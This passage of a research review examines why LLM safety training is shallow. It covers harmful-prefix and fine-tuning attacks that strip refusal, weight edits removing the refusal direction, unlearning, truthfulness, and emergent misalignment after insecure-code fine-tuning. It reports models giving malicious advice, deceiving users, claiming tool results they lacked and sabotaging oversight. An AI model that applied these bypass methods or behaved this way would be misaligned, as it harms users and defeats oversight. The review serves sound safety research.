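| Fine-tuning data | Neither remedy | Recovery training beforehand | Protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
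| Hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Recovery training held up well against fine-tuning on harmless data but poorly against fine-tuning on harmful data. It lowers the second factor in the toy example. After harmful fine-tuning, the recovery-trained model gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, so the fine-tuning probably undid its resistance later in the reply as well as its opening refusals. If the second factor had stayed low, the model would have been safe even without those refusals.

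The protected loss resisted harmful data better than ordinary fine-tuning did and let the model learn nearly as much from harmless data. It scored 98.5% on database queries, compared with 99.1% under ordinary fine-tuning, though accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. With the weak setting applied to every token, harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 86.2%. With the strong setting applied to every token, the rate stayed at 0.5%, but accuracy on mathematics fell to 2.1%. These comparisons are the paper's best evidence that protecting a few positions can preserve refusal.

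On harmless data, most of the protection came from the warmup used with the protected loss, in which the size of the updates grew gradually over the first 10 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same warmup raised the harmfulness rate to only 3.8% on conversation summaries and 3.3% on database queries, almost as low as with the protected loss. On the openly harmful examples, the warmup alone did not help, and the harmfulness rate was 89.4%. A firm with harmless data may therefore avoid much of the damage without a special loss, at least on a model like this one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three harmless datasets left the harmfulness rate of Gemma's chat model below 3%, so the amount of refusal lost this way varies a lot between models.

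Neither remedy stops a determined person who has the weights. Fine-tuning on harmful data undoes recovery training, and the protected loss works only if the person fine-tuning the model uses it. The protected loss suits a company that sells fine-tuning and keeps the weights, the use Qi and colleagues suggest.

### Why safety training stays near the surface

Qi and colleagues suggested that refusal depends on the first few tokens because training includes few replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. People who write sample refusals don't start them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it has written itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

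In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argued that once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already gives the next tokens of the refusal a high probability, so the gradients at those positions are small and training changes little there. In the two Llama base models they tested, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high, for refusals and harmful answers alike. Their theorem bounds the gradient at later positions by a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is how far the next token's probability falls short of 1. This bound forces the gradient to be small only when $\epsilon$ is close to zero. The team regards probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, but at 0.5 the bound is too loose to do this. The theorem is therefore better read as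 describing a tendency, and the team likewise says its measurements support a softer version of its assumption about these probabilities.

Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is not the whole problem. They found that a short stretch of harmful text partway through a reply could make the rest harmful, even after a long refusal. A model that only refuses for more tokens would still be vulnerable. They say a model must be able to abandon a harmful continuation wherever it starts, and propose training on the worst such cases.

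### Tests further into the reply

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, ran the same kind of test on newer models and with much longer harmful openings. They started replies with dozens to thousands of tokens of harmful text and checked whether the model broke off. On one standard set of harmful requests, 25 tokens cut refusal from about 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did better but fell below 25% after 100 tokens. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues had devised moved the weak point further into the reply but did not remove it. Models with that training refused about 40% of the time after 500 tokens, when ordinary models hardly ever did.

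The added depth was also fragile. After 50 updates on harmless instruction data, a recovery-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 refused about 10% of the time when it was 100 tokens into a harmful reply, compared with 90% before. This seems to conflict with the table above, where recovery training protected Llama-2 well against fine-tuning on harmless data, but the models and tests were different. The table's figures come from replies that the model began itself, while Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the model could escape from a harmful beginning. A model could lose that ability and still keep most of its ability to refuse when it begins the reply itself.

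Zhang and colleagues then paused replies partway, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and trained a simple classifier on the model's activations at that point to detect harmful replies. It separated harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. When used to stop replies, it halted nearly all harmful ones at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. It still detected more than 99% at a depth of 100 tokens after 1,000 updates of benign fine-tuning, and about 90% on Gemma 2 after fine-tuning on harmful data.

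A classifier that can tell harmful text from harmless text may be detecting only the topic, so its success wouldn't show that the model uses the difference. The team's other method gives stronger evidence because it needs no classifier. Inserting the marker and letting the model continue made most well-aligned models refuse more than 95% of the time, and it brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% at a depth of 500 tokens. It worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as those from DeepSeek. Fine-tuning thus seems to damage the link between harmful content and refusal more than it damages the model's representation of harm. Both methods need an operator who controls how the model runs, so they work as outside monitors, not as safeguards held in the weights.

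Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tried to make the effects of safety training deeper. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 families, in versions with refusal already removed. They used direct preference optimization, a common method that shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to prefer the safe one. Their version sorts the pairs from easy to hard for the particular model and trains on them in three stages, using the model from each stage as the point of comparison for the next.

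To measure depth, they took 200 unsafe replies and recorded at each token how much less probable the safety-trained model made it:

$$\delta(t) = \log p_{\text{before}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t).$$

Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop in log-probability was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with staged training. In natural logarithms, these drops make a typical token about 27 times and 8,100 times less probable, respectively. Even the standard method affected tokens well past the opening here, so training on preferences does not inevitably produce shallow refusal.

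Staged training suppressed 200 particular replies, but that doesn't mean it suppresses every harmful reply, and its effect on attacks was less dramatic. When the attack began the reply with harmful text, staged training cut the success rate from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B, from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama-3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B. Kumar and colleagues reported five kinds of attack on the finished models, all through the prompt or the start of the reply. None changed the weights, so the results don't show whether the extra depth would survive fine-tuning.

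A different approach is to move the decision about whether to refuse later in the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before it commits to an answer. The model's divergence from the comparison model spreads over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision and then fades. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. Much of the model's safety therefore still depends on a single point, although the training also made the text after the decision harder to corrupt.

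### Truthfulness and unlearning

All of these measurements concern refusal, and there are reasons to doubt that the same account covers the other safeguards. Researchers usually score unlearning with multiple-choice tests such as WMDP. The model doesn't have to get past an opening refusal in these tests, so nothing corresponds to the first factor in the toy example. The best-known unlearning method also targets activations, not the first words of a reply. However, a multiple-choice test measures only a single choice, so it can't show how the effect of unlearning is spread over a written answer.

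No published study appears to have measured, token by token, how far into a reply the unlearning of hazardous knowledge has an effect. The closest tests concern ordinary facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a model that had unlearned facts such as an author's name. When given the standard opening of the answer without the name, the model produced the name in about 90% of cases, more often than when it had to write the opening itself. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the form of the answer and left the fact in place, which closely resembles shallow refusal.

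*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after unlearning and found a different pattern, with the largest changes at the tokens that carry the fact. In a sentence naming Stephen King's first published novel, the change was largest at the title, *Carrie*, and much smaller at the words leading up to it. Such a token can come anywhere in a reply, so counting tokens from the beginning would not locate it. The two findings may differ because the unlearning methods differ. A large change at the token that carries the fact also doesn't prove that the fact is gone.

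Other work on unlearning uses "depth" in another sense. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls forgetting superficial if it covers only the wording used in training and deep if it also covers paraphrases. Four of the training sequences it compared led to superficial forgetting and two to deep forgetting, so the result depended on the model's training history as well as the unlearning method. This kind of depth does not concern position in a reply, so a model's forgetting could be deep in one sense but not the other.

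There seems to be no test of how far into a reply truthfulness training has an effect. A false statement can begin at any word, and no standard opening makes the rest of an answer true, so the effect is probably less concentrated at the start than it is for refusal. The closest measurement is in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which examined an add-on that adjusts a model's choice of tokens as it writes. The add-on changed 15.3% of 2,946 tokens, spread almost evenly over the early, middle and late parts of the replies (34%, 32% and 34%). It had limited success in making answers more truthful and did not change the model's weights, so this is weak evidence about the effects of truthfulness training.

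Honesty has been studied even less. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) compares models forced to answer at once with models allowed to reason first, in dilemmas where they must choose between honesty and deception. Reasoning tended to make the honest answer more likely. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, became more honest when it reasoned, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The comparison shows that when a model commits to an answer can affect its honesty, but it doesn't measure where in a reply honesty training has its effect.

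## Two ways of removing refusal and their effect on truthfulness

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) tested refusal and truthfulness on the same modified copies of six open-weight models, so its results can show whether both fail together. The models have 4 to 14 billion weights. Three are ordinary chat models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B), and the other three are related reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Halloran removed refusal from each model in two ways, giving twelve modified models to compare with the six originals.

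One method was jailbreak-tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that did the most damage in Hossain and colleagues' tests. The training data was mostly harmless text, with a small share of harmful examples. The other method edited the weights directly, without training. It found the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce activations along it.

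### Where the weight edit comes from

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the edit in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models, which had up to 72 billion weights and are all now out of date. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

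The edited models kept nearly all of their general ability. In the largest model from each of five families, accuracy on MMLU changed by between -1.4 and +0.1 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, however, fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

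Removing refusal reduces truthfulness less when the edit targets refusal more precisely. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed refusal from seven newer models, using both the original kind of direction and one optimised to leave harmless answers unchanged. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by an average of 5.6 points with the original kind and 3.1 points with the optimised one, which bypassed refusal about as well. Part of the loss with the original kind was therefore a side effect of an imprecise edit, but every model still lost between 1.8 and 4.4 points with the optimised direction.

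### Results for the six models

Halloran measured refusal as the share of StrongREJECT's harmful requests that a model declined, and measured truthfulness with two tests. In the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, the model picks among given answers and can't refuse. TofuEval asks for topic-focused summaries of city council meetings, and GPT-4o judged whether each summary was consistent with the transcript. Halloran calls the error rates on both tests hallucination rates, but neither test measures honesty.

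Each cell gives the percentage for the original model, then after fine-tuning, then after the weight edit.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Errors on TruthfulQA | Unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 / 24.6 / 38.7 | 47.2 / 60.4 / 48.1 | 34.0 / 67.3 / 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 / 24.9 / 9.9 | 53.8 / 64.0 / 56.6 | 54.7 / 96.7 / 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 / 50.8 / 22.4 | 50.6 / 59.8 / 54.1 | 30.7 / 78.0 / 30.7 |
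| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2 / 34.8 / 70.6 | 51.8 / 59.6 / 54.6 | 38.7 / 69.3 / 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4 / 21.7 / 26.2 | 58.7 / 65.6 / 64.9 | 25.3 / 91.3 / 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3 / 28.8 / 26.5 | 54.7 / 61.0 / 60.1 | 22.7 / 50.7 / 26.7 |
| Average | 74.0 / 30.9 / 32.4 | 52.8 / 61.7 / 56.4 | 34.4 / 75.6 / 32.7 |

The two methods removed about the same amount of refusal on average, 43 points for fine-tuning and 42 for the edit. Fine-tuning raised the error rate on TruthfulQA by 8.9 points and the rate of unfaithful summaries by 41.2 points. The edit raised the TruthfulQA error rate by 3.6 points and lowered the rate of unfaithful summaries by 1.7 points. This difference suggests that losing refusal is not enough by itself to make a model less truthful.

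All six fine-tuned models are joint failures, since each lost refusal and got worse on both truthfulness tests. The edited models are harder to classify. They all made more errors on TruthfulQA, but the rise was only 0.9 points for Qwen3-4B. On summaries, five of the six changed by 4 points or less, which could be chance on a test with 150 summarising tasks. The average improvement of 1.7 points on summaries comes entirely from Llama-3.1-8B.

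Llama-3.1-8B lost more refusal to the edit than any other model did, and it shows the contrast between the methods best.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Errors on TruthfulQA | 53.8% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Unfaithful summaries | 54.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| MMLU | 68.3% | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| Five common-sense and science tests, average | 73.9% | 64.9% | 73.8% |
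| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.9% | 30.9% | 80.3% |
| Help with requested cyberattacks | 98.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

The edited model refused less than the fine-tuned one and was as capable as the original. The original model was already weak on this measure of truthfulness, since over half of its summaries contained something inconsistent with the transcript. Removing refusal could barely increase compliance in the last row, because the original model already helped with nearly every cyberattack request in that test.

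### Did the models that lost most refusal lose most truthfulness?

Averages can hide a link between the two losses, so it is worth comparing the models one by one. If the same mechanism supports both safeguards, models that lost more refusal should also have lost more truthfulness. Spearman's rank correlation is a simple check. Rank the models by each loss, take the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks, and compute

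$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models. The result is +1 if the two orders are identical and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Halloran did not report these correlations, but they follow from the published results.

For fine-tuning, ranking the models by lost refusal gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the rise in TruthfulQA errors. Qwen3-4B had the largest changes, with refusal falling 74.8 points and errors rising 13.2 points. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B had the smallest, at 10.5 and 6.3 points. Only two models in the middle swap places, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 12/210 \approx +0.94$.

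For the weight edit, the correlation is about -0.41, after allowing for a tie. Llama-3.1-8B lost 88.5 points of refusal, but its error rate on TruthfulQA rose by only 2.8 points. Its reasoning version lost 19.2 points of refusal, and its error rate rose by 6.2 points.

There are only six models, in three related pairs. If the ranks were random, six of the 720 possible orders would agree at least as closely as the fine-tuning results do, so the +0.94 is unlikely to be pure luck, though the -0.41 could easily be. But the correlation under fine-tuning also depends on the test, and it drops to +0.03 when unfaithful summaries replace TruthfulQA errors.

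The +0.94 correlation may also reflect where the models started. They rank in the same order by initial refusal as by refusal lost to fine-tuning. The six models' error rates on TruthfulQA also moved closer together, from a range of 47.2% to 58.7% before fine-tuning to a range of 59.6% to 65.6% after it. Models that began with strong refusal and fairly good truthfulness had more of both to lose, and that alone could produce much of the correlation.

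### Lost truthfulness or lost ability

The models may have become less truthful after fine-tuning only because it damaged them in general. If so, it would be misleading to call truthfulness a safeguard that failed.

Halloran's ability tests support this reading. The average score on seven of them fell by 13.4% after fine-tuning and by 2.2% after the edit. The worst damage was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Scores on it fell by at least 27 points in five of the six fine-tuned models. The harmless part of the training data may partly explain this, since it consisted of book passages to continue, which give a model no practice in following instructions.

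The fine-tuned models were also less useful to an attacker than you would expect from their low refusal rates. Halloran had each model write jailbreak prompts against two other models, giving twelve comparisons per method. The fine-tuned models did worse than the originals in six of the twelve, while the edited models did better in all twelve.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B is hard to fit into this account, however. Fine-tuning lowered its average ability score by only 2.8% and its IFEval score only from 38.0% to 37.4%, but its TruthfulQA errors rose by 7.8 points and its unfaithful summaries rose from 38.7% to 69.3%. Across all six fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between lost ability and the rise in TruthfulQA errors is only about +0.09, so general damage measured this way doesn't predict which models became less truthful.

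The ability tests may miss the relevant damage. In most of the seven, the model chooses among short answers, whereas in TofuEval it reads a dialogue of 800 to 1,200 words and writes a summary. A model could get worse at keeping track of a long text and still pick the right option on a science question. Halloran ran no test of long-form writing apart from the truthfulness test, so the results don't show whether the model became less inclined to stick to the source or less able to.

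The edited chat models allow a cleaner comparison because their abilities hardly changed. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, refusal fell by 58 to 89 points, while average ability fell by no more than 0.6%. Their TruthfulQA errors rose by 0.9 to 3.5 points, and their summaries were at least about as faithful as before.

Arditi and colleagues' suggestion that TruthfulQA is close in topic to refused requests doesn't seem enough to explain the small rise in errors. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested the same kind of change on WMDP, whose questions on hazardous knowledge are at least as close to refused requests. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B left its multiple-choice answers essentially unchanged, though it made the model less likely to refuse the open-ended questions. Perhaps TruthfulQA is different because its wrong options are popular myths, and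 the refusal direction carries some general caution that helps a model avoid them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Fine-tuning on partly harmful data doesn't always reduce truthfulness much either. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions with some harmful examples mixed in. The share of StrongREJECT requests to which the model gave an unsafe reply rose from 0.3% to 71.9%. Its accuracy on the stricter of two multiple-choice scores for TruthfulQA went from 34.8% to 34.5%, and its average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 67.2% to 69.3%.

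This is close to the opposite of Halloran's result, which came from a similar attack on a related model. The harmless part of the data and the strength of the training both differed, and either could explain the difference in results. The large loss of truthfulness in Halloran's fine-tuned models is therefore probably a result of how those runs went, not an automatic consequence of losing refusal.

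### How models represent truthfulness and refusal

Looking inside the models offers another way to ask whether the two safeguards depend on each other. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with the chat models made from them. To find a truthfulness direction, they gave a model simple statements such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India", some true and some false, and took the difference between its average activations on the two sets:

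$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}.$$

They found the refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests.

The truthfulness direction was nearly the same before and after post-training. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, a classifier built from the base model's direction distinguished true from false statements in the chat model about as well as one built from the chat model's own direction. On statements about cities, the base model's direction gave 95.9% accuracy and the chat model's gave 94.7%. Across six sets of statements, the two differed by at most 3.8 percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also flipped the chat model's true-or-false verdicts as effectively as using the chat model's own direction.

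A model acquires its representation of truth mostly in pre-training, while the refusal direction that a chat model uses forms largely in post-training. The Llama chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model lowered it only to 95%. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen and Gemma models. The base model did refuse 21% of harmful requests, so some tendency to refuse existed before post-training.

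This fits the results of the weight edit, since there is no obvious reason for a change aimed at something added in post-training to disturb something older. The geometry also supports this, because removing the refusal direction would erase the truthfulness direction only if the two were very close. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of the truthfulness direction's length remains, which is 99.5% at $c = 0.1$ and 87% even at $c = 0.5$. Du and colleagues compared each direction across versions of a model, so their results don't establish the value of $c$ within one model.

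There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the truthfulness direction. It separates a model's activations on true and false statements about cities or chemical elements. TruthfulQA tests whether the model avoids popular myths, which is harder. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, a false answer that draws on real knowledge about its subject could produce internal states much like those of a correct answer.

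The evidence for a correctness direction also differs between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a clear refusal direction in small models but no usable correctness direction in Qwen3-1.7B, where features of the question predicted correctness almost as well as the candidate direction did. Llama showed much stronger signs of a correctness direction on the same data.

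Mahmoud and colleagues found that some attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct contributed both to refusals and to false answers. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information from one token to another. When the team pushed the model's activations towards truthfulness, TruthfulQA accuracy on held-out questions rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but unsafe replies on StrongREJECT rose from 0.3% to 66.5%. With a weaker push, accuracy rose to 15.6% and unsafe replies only to 2.8%.

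In that experiment the model became more truthful as it lost refusal, so the two did not fail together. The overlap could still help explain why fine-tuning did more harm than the edit in Halloran's study. A single head can write information along several directions. The edit blocks one direction and leaves the rest of the head's output alone, while fine-tuning adjusts the head's weights without protecting its other functions. Halloran didn't examine the activations of the twelve models, so this explanation is only a guess. A researcher could test it by checking whether a truthfulness classifier built on an original model still works on the fine-tuned copy.

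Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that each control it, some of which work independently of one another, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also disputes the single-direction account. An edit that removes one direction may leave other routes to refusal in place, which could partly explain why the edit lowered refusal by only 10.6 points in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

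In Halloran's last experiment, further fine-tuning the edited models on ordinary instruction data, chosen to be helpful and not to teach refusal in particular, restored some refusal in every model. One of the reasoning models refused more than it had originally. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, harmless instruction data had weakened refusal, so the effect of such data depends on the state of the model that receives it. The retrained models were still about as truthful and capable as before. These results suggest that the edited models kept most of what they needed to recognise a harmful request, and that the edit mainly cut the link between recognising such a request and declining it.

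## Fine-tuning on insecure code and its effect on honesty and refusal

Jailbreak-tuning and the weight edit both target refusal, and any loss of truthfulness is a side effect. The insecure-code training data contains no harmful requests, but fine-tuning on it can make a model deceive people and give malicious answers while still refusing much of what it refused before.

### The original experiment

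In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humans. They used the term emergent misalignment for this spread of bad behaviour from one narrow training task to unrelated areas.

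The main test has eight questions. GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, being harmless and well-meaning) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff excludes gibberish. The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

Two control datasets help to explain the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure answers also did not produce it when the user's requests said that the flawed code was for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The insecure code alone therefore can't have caused the change, which depended on the intention that the code implied in context.

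The effect of insecure-code training varies a lot between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that it lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, it lowers alignment only in versions specialised for coding. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measures the effect as the gap between versions of the same model trained on insecure and secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little.

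### A model trained to comply

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to accept harmful requests. This copy complied far more often on StrongREJECT than the insecure-code copy, but the insecure-code copy did worse on the open-ended questions, on TruthfulQA and on tests of deception. This suggests that honesty did not depend on refusal, since the copy that had lost more refusal was less deceptive.

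*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, tested a purer example of a model trained to comply, a "helpful-only" GPT-4o. Its developers had removed refusals from its post-training data and then rewarded it for answering every request. On a stricter test with 44 questions, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked about ordinary problems, and most of the rest were insults or reckless instructions. The other questions did not elicit bad behaviour.

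Wang and colleagues suspect that the helpful-only model's suicide recommendations are a side effect of training it to comply, but the damage was narrow. Fine-tuning that model on insecure code or bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning. Refusal training had therefore neither protected the ordinary model nor made it more vulnerable.

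Under reinforcement learning, however, the helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Refusal training may therefore offer some protection when the model has to discover the bad behaviour itself.

### Measuring deception directly

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, used MASK to test honesty in the strict sense. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, and control copies on correct data from the same fields. On the part of MASK that asks for disinformation, the control trained on correct code scored 71.2 for honesty, and a copy trained on insecure code scored 36.8. On a part about stating facts, the honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 with wrong mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 with bad medical advice. Wrong mathematics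 did not lower honesty on the disinformation part.

The second test, DeceptionBench, gave weaker evidence than MASK that honesty fell. The overall deception rate was 26.9% for the unmodified model, 24.7% for the code control, and 31.6% for the copy trained on subtly insecure code. The copy trained on severely insecure code had a rate of 26.8%, no higher than the unmodified model. The results for single categories are noisier still, since many are multiples of one sixteenth and so probably rest on about 16 scenarios each.

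A small amount of bad data can make a model less honest. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on an ordinary instruction dataset with 1% bad medical answers mixed in, and its honesty score on MASK's factual items fell by a quarter compared with the unmodified model. With 5% to 20% bad data, MMLU scores barely moved or rose, so a firm that tested only ability would miss the loss of honesty.

To find out whether honesty and refusal fail together, researchers have to measure both on the same copies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did this with EMERGE, a benchmark of eight kinds of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 modified models. They left out test items from the same field as the training data and measured how much each behaviour increased:

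$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A rise in deception from 60% to 80% of answers is half of the possible increase, so $\Delta = 0.5$. The values in the table are averages over the 13 datasets, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Deception ($\Delta$) | Dangerous content ($\Delta$) | Refusal rate | Ability |
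|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.643 | -6.3 | -6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.275 | -4.1 | -1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.408 | 0.172 | -2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.587 | 0.083 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.583 | 0.105 | +3.8 | -5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.334 | 0.088 | -1.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case of a model becoming more deceptive while its refusal rate, output of dangerous content and ability hardly changed. Before fine-tuning, the models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of answers on this test, so a $\Delta$ of 0.425 means a rise of about 13 to 23 percentage points.

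Ministral-3-14B is closer to a joint failure, although its loss of ability may account for part of the change. Its refusal rate fell by only 6 points, yet dangerous content rose by nearly two thirds of what was possible. The refusal rate is an incomplete measure because a model can respond safely to a risky question without refusing it, for instance with a warning. The fine-tuning seems to have replaced many such responses with harmful ones.

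Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA, the fine-tuning method they used, didn't reach much of this model's unusual architecture.

Insecure code had little effect in this study. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, though it raised discrimination by 0.18. A dataset of wrong mathematics also scored zero on those questions but raised deception by 0.31, so the questions can completely miss a loss of honesty. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in models trained to cheat on programming tasks. These models scored 0% on the team's misalignment test but were more likely than honest controls to claim results from tools they didn't have and to sabotage oversight.

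### Erosion or a persona

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) offers one of the two main explanations for why narrow training has such broad effects. It argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training, so the base model's behaviour returns and nothing new emerges.

His evidence comes from the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a copy of the chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code model gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer expressing a wish to be able to kill dangerous people, and the chat model gave it a much lower one. He also computed an "alignment direction", the average difference between the chat model's and the base model's activations on insecure code. The insecure-code model's activations along this direction resembled the chat model's in the early layers and drifted towards the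 base model's in the deeper ones.

The second result is weaker than it looks because Giordani defined the direction using insecure code, which the third model was also trained on. Some movement back along that direction would be expected whatever happened elsewhere. Giordani partly addressed this by showing that one of the main directions along which chat training had changed the model's response to insecure code was very similar to the main direction for toxic conversations. If both depend on the same mechanism, training on insecure code could damage it and affect conversation too. But Giordani did not alter the directions to test whether behaviour changed.

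Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pre-training, where the text includes many villains, cynics and people who give bad advice on purpose. Such a character would write insecure code, so the training makes the model imitate it more, including its other habits.

They looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. The feature also perfectly separated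 the aligned from the misaligned models in the main set of fine-tuned models.

The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero, so it could be useful as an early warning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Activating a single one of these features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

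The erosion explanation predicts joint failure more definitely. Post-training installs refusal and encourages honest, careful answers, so if fine-tuning wears away post-training as a whole, refusal and honesty should decline together. The copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code doesn't fit this well, because it was more deceptive than the copy trained to comply but also refused more. The helpful-only model doesn't fit well either, because it had no refusal training to wear away and became just as misaligned, though it did have other post-training that could have eroded.

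The persona account predicts that a model loses whichever safeguards conflict with the character it adopts, so honesty can fail while refusal survives. In line with this, Wang and colleagues found that adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. However, the account is hard to test because it can accommodate almost any combination of failures. The toxic persona feature also responds strongly to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role, so you would expect it to weaken refusal at least somewhat.

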